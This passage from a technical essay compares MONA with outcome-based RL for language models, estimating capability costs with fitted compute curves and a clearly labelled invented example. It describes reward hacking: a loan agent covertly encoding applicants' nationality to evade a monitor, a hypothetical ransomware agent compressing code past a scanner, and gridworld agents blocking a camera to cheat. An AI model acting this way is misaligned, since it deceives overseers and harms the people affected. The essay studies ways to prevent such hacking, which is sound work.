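| SPRO | The model's own changes during training, combined with the final answer | Yes |
| Matching worked solutions | Calculations in a worked solution | Yes |
| MONA | An overseer's judgement, without seeing what follows | No |

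MONA is the only method in the table that blocks reinforcement from later steps. The other four keep most of what makes outcome-based RL powerful and potentially unsafe, so evidence that they work well or use few resources does not show that MONA does.

### What the comparisons found

The four methods do have something to say about whether more detailed feedback helps a model learn. Each of them beat an outcome-based baseline in at least one main comparison:

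| Method and model size | Test | Outcome-based score | Process-based score | Training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRS, 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 69.7% | 74.9% | 16 attempts per problem for outcome-based, 8 for PROGRS |
| SPRO, 7 billion | Average of seven mathematics and programming tests | 32.3% | 36.6% | 432 updates each |
| AttnRL, 1.5 billion | Average of six mathematics tests | 55.0% | 57.2% | 800 updates for outcome-based, 500 for AttnRL |
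| AttnRL, 7 billion | Average of the same six tests | 66.3% | 68.7% | Not broken down |
| Matching worked solutions, 0.5 billion | GSM8K, grade-school problems | 53.8% | 63.7% | 580 updates each |

The baseline was DAPO for PROGRS and GRPO for the others. The 12.9% improvement in SPRO's abstract is a relative gain, from 34.2% to 38.6%, on a different set of tests.

The largest gap, almost 10 points, is among the least certain because Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once. The run with a 90% process-based reward scored 61.1%, and the run with an even mix of process and outcome rewards scored 57.4%. But the run with a 10% process-based reward scored 49.3%, below the purely outcome-based run. That low score could come from a conflict between the two rewards or from ordinary variation between runs.

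Although the process-only model gave better answers, its reasoning was valid less often. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model. The paper's abstract reports the opposite. The process-only model's solutions also differed more in length from the worked solutions.

The PROGRS results depend on how training uses the step scores. Without the comparison among wrong attempts, the MATH-500 score fell to 67.8%, slightly below DAPO's 68.4% with the same 8 attempts per problem. With 4 attempts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.1%, while four other ways of using the step scores gave 60.9% to 65.7%.

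The advantage was also less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS scored higher than a DAPO baseline on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but lower on the AMC 2023 competition (57.0% against 66.0%). This fits the survey's conclusion that step-level rewards have no clear advantage in RL and that outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### Counting the cost of the step scores

A comparison at an equal number of updates can be misleading if one method's updates take longer. Wu and colleagues timed theirs, and included PRIME, a method that trains a separate scoring model alongside the main one:

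| Method | Seconds per update | Seconds spent on scoring | Average score after 432 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 272 | 0.07 | 32.3% |
| PRIME | 1,068 | 475 | 33.4% |
| SPRO | 228 | 0.20 | 36.6% |

PRIME was 1.1 points ahead of GRPO, but GRPO could have made nearly 1,700 updates in the time PRIME took to make 432. SPRO was faster than both, mainly because its answers were shorter, and it reached GRPO's accuracy with 29% of the GPU-hours. This is the best evidence among the four that step-level feedback can reduce total compute.

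AttnRL has no scoring model, but it has to generate extra continuations. Including those, its training took 16% longer than GRPO's for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some of its advantage probably doesn't come from process rewards, because it also drops attempts that provide no training signal and adjusts the batch to make up for them, which outcome-based recipes can do too. TreeRL, an earlier method with the same kind of step values but without those improvements, took 25% longer than GRPO and scored only 0.1 points higher.

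Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not fully count the cost of scoring. The scoring model has 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the 1.5-billion-parameter model it helps to train. A rough estimate shows how much this could matter. Reading or generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. For the small model, that makes 12 billion operations per token, and reading the token once with the scoring model adds 14 billion. Eight scored attempts would then take slightly more arithmetic than 16 unscored ones of the same length. (The difference in GPU-hours would be smaller than this suggests, because reading finished text uses a chip more efficiently than generating it.)

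Palandye and colleagues used a simple program to match calculations, which should take very little compute. But their method needs a worked solution for every training problem, which can be expensive to write for harder tasks.

None of the four comparisons includes a fitted performance ceiling, so a higher score may only reflect faster learning. The runs were also small. Based on the times above, SPRO's 432 updates took about 220 GPU-hours on eight older chips, while even the first-stage runs by Khatri and colleagues used at least 3,500 GPU-hours.

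Stability is another open question. Wu and colleagues tested two simpler versions of their method, and both collapsed. One fell from 35.6% accuracy at update 120 to 11.4% at update 160, and the other fell from 38.4% at update 400 to 11.1% by update 412.

### What each method should do to the curve

The effects on $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ therefore have to be inferred from how the methods work. What follows is reasoning, not measurement.

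For step rewards estimated from outcomes, the clearest effect should be on the midpoint. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, more specific feedback should reduce the number of updates the model needs. If a method needs $f$ times fewer updates and each update costs $g$ times as much, then

$$C_{\text{mid, new}} = \frac{g}{f}\, C_{\text{mid}}$$

PRIME's updates took 3.9 times as long as GRPO's, so PRIME would have to reach the same performance in 3.9 times fewer updates to match GRPO's training time. If PRIME reduces the number of updates needed by the same factor throughout training, $B$ does not change.

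Scoring each step could lower the ceiling $A$, raise it or leave it about the same. Accurate step scores reward the same behaviour as the final reward, so $A$ should change little. Inaccurate ones may lower $A$, since the model can learn to write steps that score well but do not solve the problem. But step scores can also rank failed attempts, which lets the model learn from problems it never solves, so $A$ might rise.

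MONA should also give faster feedback, at least on tasks with many steps, because each action gets its own reward without the noise from later events. If the approval is accurate and easy to obtain, the model should need fewer updates to learn what the overseer already understands. The midpoint in GPU-hours could still come later if a large model has to assess every step. GPU-hours would not include human overseers' time, which may be the larger expense.

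An overseer probably judges familiar steps better than unfamiliar ones. Progress might then be quick at first and slow down as the remaining gains depend more on steps that are harder to judge. This would spread the gains over a wider range of compute, giving a smaller $B$. This is the least certain of the predictions, because a different mixture of tasks could easily reverse it.

The ceiling is where MONA differs most from ordinary RL, and two of the theorems in Farquhar and colleagues help to explain why. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward that a particular expert would go on to earn after it. MONA then chooses

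$$\arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\,V_{\text{expert}}(s')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $V_{\text{expert}}(s')$ is what the expert would earn from there. In other words, the model picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over immediately afterwards. The theorems show that a model trained perfectly in this way does at least as well as the expert, and that it is optimal if the expert is. It can do much better than the expert if small improvements at many steps add up.

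Ordinary RL goes further because, each time the model improves, it revalues actions by what the improved model will do next, which can reveal still better actions. Under MONA with a fixed overseer, approval is always based on how the expert would continue. A move that pays off only with a follow-up the expert would never find gets little approval, however long training lasts. More compute brings the model closer to its ceiling without raising it. When outcome rewards are reliable, MONA's ceiling should therefore be no higher than that of well-run ordinary RL, and probably lower on tasks that reward surprising strategies.

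A better overseer can raise the cap. Before approving a step, the overseer can ask the agent to explain it, consult other AI systems or commission research. Because this happens during training, it can take much longer than would be practical once the model is in use. If the overseer learns to recognise a new kind of good plan, the model can learn it too. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the theorems would put no limit on MONA below the best possible performance.

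This reply is sound, but it changes what a developer has to forecast. Improving the overseer changes the recipe, so a curve fitted to runs that used the old approval no longer gives the right ceiling. More careful judgements also take more resources per step, which can push the midpoint later. Some improvements also add risks. An agent that explains its actions has more opportunity to make a bad step sound good, and an overseer who learns by watching how the agent's plans turn out lets outcomes influence the approval again.

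## Measuring the capability cost of a safer recipe with fitted curves

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves only to outcome-based recipes, and Farquhar and colleagues trained models with MONA but fitted no curves. A developer could still use the forecasting method to estimate how much capability a model loses when trained with MONA. They would train one model with each kind of recipe, fit a curve to each run and compare the two. The example below illustrates this comparison with a hypothetical myopic recipe, whose numbers are invented.

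### Three measures of the cost

Write $o$ for the outcome-based recipe and $m$ for the myopic one. The capability cost can mean any of these:

- The *ceiling cost*, $A_o - A_m$, is the pass rate that no amount of extra compute will recover.
- The *budget cost*, $R_o(C) - R_m(C)$, is the pass rate lost at a particular amount of compute. It is negative wherever the myopic recipe is ahead.
- The *compute multiplier*, $C_m(R)/C_o(R)$, is how many times as much compute the myopic recipe needs to reach a particular pass rate.

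The multiplier uses the earlier formula for the compute at which a run reaches a share $s$ of its gain, $C = C_{\text{mid}}\,(s/(1-s))^{1/B}$. Substituting $s = (R - R_0)/(A - R_0)$ gives

$$C = C_{\text{mid}} \left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}$$

The multiplier is this expression for the myopic recipe divided by the same expression for the outcome-based one.

If the two recipes start from the same model and have the same ceiling and exponent, the multiplier is the ratio of their midpoints, $C_{\text{mid},m}/C_{\text{mid},o}$, at every pass rate. If only the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with the pass rate. With exponents of 1.5 for the myopic recipe and 1.92 for the other, it nearly doubles between 50% and 99% of the total gain.

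A lower ceiling matters much more. As the target $R$ approaches $A_m$, the term $A_m - R$ shrinks towards zero and the compute that the myopic recipe needs grows without limit, while the outcome-based recipe reaches the same level with finite compute. The myopic recipe cannot reach targets above $A_m$. A claim that myopic training needs, say, 1.3 times the compute therefore means little without the target pass rate.

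### An invented example

Suppose that fits to long runs gave these parameters:

| Recipe | $R_0$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Myopic (invented) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 2,000 |

The first row uses the published ScaleRL fit with an assumed starting pass rate. The second row assumes that feedback on each step speeds up learning, while the overseer's limits lower the ceiling. The curves give these pass rates:

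| Compute (GPU-hours) | Outcome-based | Myopic | Budget cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.420 | 0.440 | −2.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.518 | 0.530 | −1.1 |
| 8,000 | 0.579 | 0.567 | 1.2 |
| 16,000 | 0.601 | 0.577 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 3.0 |

(The last column comes from unrounded pass rates.)

The curves cross at about 5,500 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would conclude that the safer one performs slightly better. At that point the outcome-based run has made 70% of its gain and the myopic run 82%, so neither fitted ceiling is trustworthy yet. Both pass 90% by about 8,000 GPU-hours.

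The compute multiplier looks like this:

| Target pass rate | Outcome-based (GPU-hours) | Myopic (GPU-hours) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.55 | 5,300 | 5,200 | 1.0 |
| 0.57 | 6,900 | 8,900 | 1.3 |
| 0.579 | 8,000 | 25,900 | 3.2 |
| 0.5799 | 8,100 | 73,800 | 9.1 |
| 0.58 | 8,100 | Never | Infinite |

Near the ceiling, closing 90% of the remaining gap takes about 2.8 times as much compute. A myopic run of 100,000 GPU-hours reaches only the performance that the outcome-based recipe reaches in about 8,100 GPU-hours.

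Near the lower ceiling, a trivial increase in the target pass rate can raise the multiplier sharply. Moving the target from 0.57 to 0.579, less than one point, more than doubles it. The multiplier is most useful for targets well below the lower ceiling, and a developer who quotes it should also give the difference between the two ceilings.

A myopic recipe could have a lower ceiling and also approach it more slowly. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2.2, the budget cost at 16,000 GPU-hours would be 3.3 points, more than the ceiling cost of 3, because the myopic run would still be catching up. A budget cost can therefore overstate or understate the permanent loss.

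### How much of a three-point gap is noise

Khatri and colleagues put the error margin for a fitted ceiling at 0.02. If both estimates in the example were off by that much, the true ceilings could be 0.63 and 0.56, or 0.59 and 0.60. The safer recipe could therefore lower the ceiling by as much as 7 points or raise it by as much as 1, so a three-point gap is barely detectable with one run of each recipe.

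The multiplier is even more sensitive to errors in the myopic ceiling. If the ceiling were two points higher, at 0.60, and nothing else changed, the multiplier at a pass rate of 0.57 would be 0.8, so the safer recipe would need less compute instead of slightly more. If the ceiling were two points lower, at 0.56, the model would never reach 0.57.

With the same errors, the budget cost at 16,000 GPU-hours would fall between 0.4 and 4.4 points. That range is still wide, but a developer who has run both recipes for that long can measure the budget cost directly instead of relying on a curve. The budget cost at a realistic budget is probably the best of the three as a headline figure, and the fitted ceilings can be used to judge whether the gap will widen in a longer run.

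Noise can also lead developers to conclude too soon that a safer method doesn't reduce capability. If one run of each method gives fitted ceilings one point apart, a true loss of three or four points is still quite possible. A developer who claims the loss is small should report the largest loss consistent with the data as well as the best estimate.

### Setting up a fair pair of runs

Both runs should start from the same saved copy of the model, so that they share $R_0$, and train on the same tasks. The developer should test them on the same held-out problems at the same amounts of compute. An unusually hard set of test problems then lowers both curves, and much of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Random variation in the sampled answers still affects the result. With the 16,000-answer test that Khatri and colleagues used, it can give the difference between two measurements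 a standard error of almost 0.6 points.

Repeated runs deal with the larger source of error. If fitted ceilings from separate runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.02, a cautious reading of the published margin, one run of each recipe gives a standard error of 0.028 for the difference, about the size of the gap in the example. Four runs of each reduce it to 0.014, which makes a three-point gap reasonably clear, at about twice the standard error. Those eight runs, at 16,000 GPU-hours each, take 128,000 GPU-hours, more than the longest run in the ScaleRL study. The published margin also comes from repeats of a single stable recipe, so it may be wrong for a myopic one.

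A fair comparison would give each recipe the same number of trial runs and the same compute for tuning. ScaleRL came out of extensive testing, so a first attempt at a myopic recipe would probably lose some performance just from lack of tuning. Step rewards can also differ from outcome rewards in size and variability, so the best learning rate or batch size for one may not suit the other. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to a specific measure. That was enough to see whether reward hacking appeared, but estimating lost capability requires more careful tuning.

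The myopic recipe's compute should include the overseer's. Including it moves the midpoint of the recipe's curve to higher compute and raises every value of the multiplier by the same factor. Suppose approval adds 50% to the GPU-hours of every update in the invented example. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the myopic recipe's lead of 1.1 points becomes a deficit of 3.6, but at 16,000 its deficit grows only from 2.4 points to 2.8. Leaving out the overseer's compute therefore distorts comparisons of short runs most. A developer should report human overseers' time separately.

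### Which score to plot

When the reward is flawed, developers should fit the curve to a trusted score that they never use for training. In the test-writing experiment, MONA scored lower than ordinary RL on the reward that both methods trained on, but higher on separate, high-quality tests. Curves fitted to the reward would have made MONA look less capable, even though it wrote better code.

The loan experiment shows how large this error can be. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that judged by cash flow alone would be right in 70% of cases, while one that encoded nationality in the rewritten text could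 be right in all of them. Curves fitted to this reward could show a ceiling up to 30 points lower for the safer recipe, and the entire gap would come from preventing discrimination, as the designers intended.

The ordinary RL model conveyed nationality subtly, through how it described an applicant's finances. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income. In a better test, they swapped nationalities across many applications and checked whether the decisions got worse. Ordinary RL's score fell sharply, while MONA's did not.

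A developer should also plot the training reward, because a growing gap between reward and trusted score is a sign of hacking. Hacking can also change late in a run. In the loan task, the agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between its two steps, and later found a better one that relied on both steps. If the trusted score starts to fall, the developer should treat the outcome-based run as collapsed.

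Capability can be lost because later rewards no longer reinforce earlier steps or because the overseer gives poor approval, and further runs can separate these two causes. If a task is simple enough for the developer to calculate ideal approval, a myopic run with that approval shows how much of the loss a better overseer could recover. A myopic run with no approval shows whether the approval matters.

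That second check would have been useful in the loan task. The team once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. The task is therefore weak evidence about how much capability good approval preserves.

### Why single-turn mathematics would show no cost

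In the ScaleRL runs, the model writes one answer and receives one reward. If the whole answer counts as one step, there are no later rewards to ignore, so myopic training is the same as ordinary RL. Repeating those runs with myopic training would be the easiest experiment, but the two curves would differ only by chance, and the developer would report no loss of capability.

Dividing the reasoning into steps would make the methods differ, but the experiment would then mostly measure how well an overseer judges steps in a derivation. The overseer is least needed there because a program can already check the final answer. Those steps also affect only the answer, whereas an agent's early actions can change files, gather information or alter the tests that grade its later work.

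A useful experiment needs tasks in which early actions help later. A coding agent might spend the first five of its twenty turns building a debugging tool. If the tool helps, outcome-based RL reinforces those five turns even if nobody understood why the agent was building it. MONA reinforces them only if the overseer sees in advance why the tool would be useful. Two-step tasks like those in the MONA experiments leave little room for this sort of preparation. The MONA team used a gridworld for longer tasks because such tasks were not tractable with language models.

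A developer could reasonably fit a pair of curves for each of four task lengths: 2, 5, 10 and 20 turns. If the loss in ceiling grows steadily with the number of turns, the lost credit is probably the cause. The developer should also separate tasks that have a reliable checker and no useful hack from tasks with a known hack. The first set measures the capability lost under the safer recipe, and the second measures the hacking it prevents. Averaging the two could make a real loss and a real benefit cancel out.

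Step size also matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than what the agent would need to do unacceptable harm in a single step. Larger steps leave more room for ordinary learning within each step, so they should reduce the capability loss, but they also leave more room for hacking that MONA does not prevent. A loss measured at one step size may therefore be quite wrong for another.

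Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, suggested in online comments that each step for an agent operating a computer contain perhaps 100 clicks or similar actions instead of one. Shah also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which seemed mostly safe and would catch simple mistakes.

The comments addressed a worry that the agent would learn to please its judges and accomplish nothing. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on "Menu" when the task is to book a table, the overseer is unlikely to make the same mistake twice in a row, and can still approve going back and then clicking the right link. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes. Fitting a curve to each agent's results could provide that comparison.

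### A reproduction that cannot separate slow learning from a ceiling

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the gridworld's perfect approval with learned approval. This is a useful case because the drop in performance looks enormous and its cause is unclear.

Heath first checked the original result in the MONA team's released data. The agent trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from training runs of about a million steps, which Heath did not repeat.

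For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval for a move was the first estimate minus the second. Heath varied the amount of classifier data, the calibration method, the agent's horizon and the length of training (768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps).

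None of the runs with learned approval returned to strong reward hacking. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, which lasted 1,536 steps, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. If a step is one move, that run was only about 30 full-length episodes long. The comparison is therefore between an agent that had barely started and one with about 650 times as much training:

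| Approval | Training steps | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned, best calibrated run | 1,536 | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The 88-point gap could reflect a lower ceiling, slower progress toward the same ceiling, or both. Two curves that start at zero and have an exponent of 1.5 can both pass through 11.9% at 1,536 steps, one with a ceiling of 15% and a midpoint of about 630 steps, the other with a ceiling of 99.9% and a midpoint of about 5,800. On the first curve, further training with the learned approval would add at most about 3 points, while on the second it could eventually add about 88.

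The two curves would separate quickly, reaching about 14% and 28% at 3,072 steps. Heath's sweep included runs of that length, but the best calibrated run was not one of them. This is at most weak evidence for a low ceiling, because Heath ran most settings only once and the random variation between runs could be large.

Heath favours under-training as the explanation for the poor performance, which is plausible given how short the runs were. The average true return was −0.363, roughly what an agent would receive if it usually ran out of time, given the penalty of 0.01 per move and the limit of 50 moves.

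The absence of hacking is equally hard to interpret. An agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to learn to block the camera and push in two. Heath also points out that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour. With longer training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or start to cheat, and we can't tell which from the short runs.

A better test would train agents with perfect and learned approval for the same number of steps, using the same software, at budgets from about a thousand steps to a million. Several runs at each setting would show how much the results vary by chance. Heath's programs differ from the original in the agent's neural network, the scaling of rewards and the use of parallel environments, so the perfect-approval agent would have to be rerun too. Because the environment is tiny, fitting the two curves would probably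 take less compute here than anywhere else, although the ceilings would not carry over to language models.

### Whether the cost is worth paying now

No one in this dispute can cite a measured cost. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, but wanted to study it before developers need it, mainly because monitoring may fail in more capable systems. They imagine an agent that has learned to make money by sending ransomware, and a developer who penalises it whenever a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary RL may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA should not teach this, because compression would not look more useful to an overseer, even one who had never thought about it.

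The team compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In a later update, they add that people who want AI systems to automate safety research will have to solve reward hacking to do it safely, because the rewards for that research are hard to specify.

Critics doubt that MONA is the best use of the performance a developer is willing to give up for safety. They argue that the AI systems that first speed up safety research may not have dangerous reward hacks that their developers can't see. In that case, the developer would do better to use weaker models where they suffice, or to restrict and monitor stronger ones as if they were untrustworthy. They also expect that if long-horizon optimisation starts to cause visible problems, the engineers responsible for performance will shorten the horizon for ordinary commercial reasons,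 and that they will have learned little from experiments on toy tasks.

In reply to the second objection, engineers may see the problems without seeing their cause. Suppose a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because its code then runs faster. Bugs appear months later, and the engineers fix them one at a time and blame bad luck. Without a myopic agent for comparison, they would not discover that long-horizon training was responsible. On a trusted score that counted those later bugs, an agent trained with MONA might even do better than the one trained over long horizons.

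Supporters also argue that delaying work on MONA will make it harder to adopt later. The training algorithm is not much harder to run than ordinary RL, but very little is known about how to give approval that makes a model perform well. A developer who first tries MONA in an emergency would probably get a poor model and abandon the method. This is a good argument for researching MONA now, but a weaker one for using it in products.

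Some developers prefer outcome rewards for safety reasons. Rewarding a model's written reasoning step by step may teach it to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. This concern is weaker if the overseer sees only the agent's actions, because approval then puts less pressure on the agent's private reasoning. But that approval may also be less accurate, which would raise the capability cost.

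The two sides disagree less than it first appears. A critic who would rather give up that performance for something else could change position if the loss were tiny, or if there were good evidence that MONA prevents hidden hacks with catastrophic consequences. Fitted curves could show whether the loss is tiny for a particular model and set of tasks, but not whether MONA prevents such hacks, because a pass rate does not measure how much harm a rare failure would do.

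Part of the case against using MONA now has also weakened. In 2025 the team could say that current systems worked in relatively low-stakes settings. According to *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Anthropic has since paused its riskiest RL work because of how the training was teaching its models to act. That account doesn't connect the behaviour specifically to multi-step reward hacking, so it doesn't show that MONA would have helped. But if the alternative is to stop some outcome-based training altogether, a developer should compare the myopic recipe's curve with the performance of a model without that training. A recipe with a ceiling three points lower might then be a gain.
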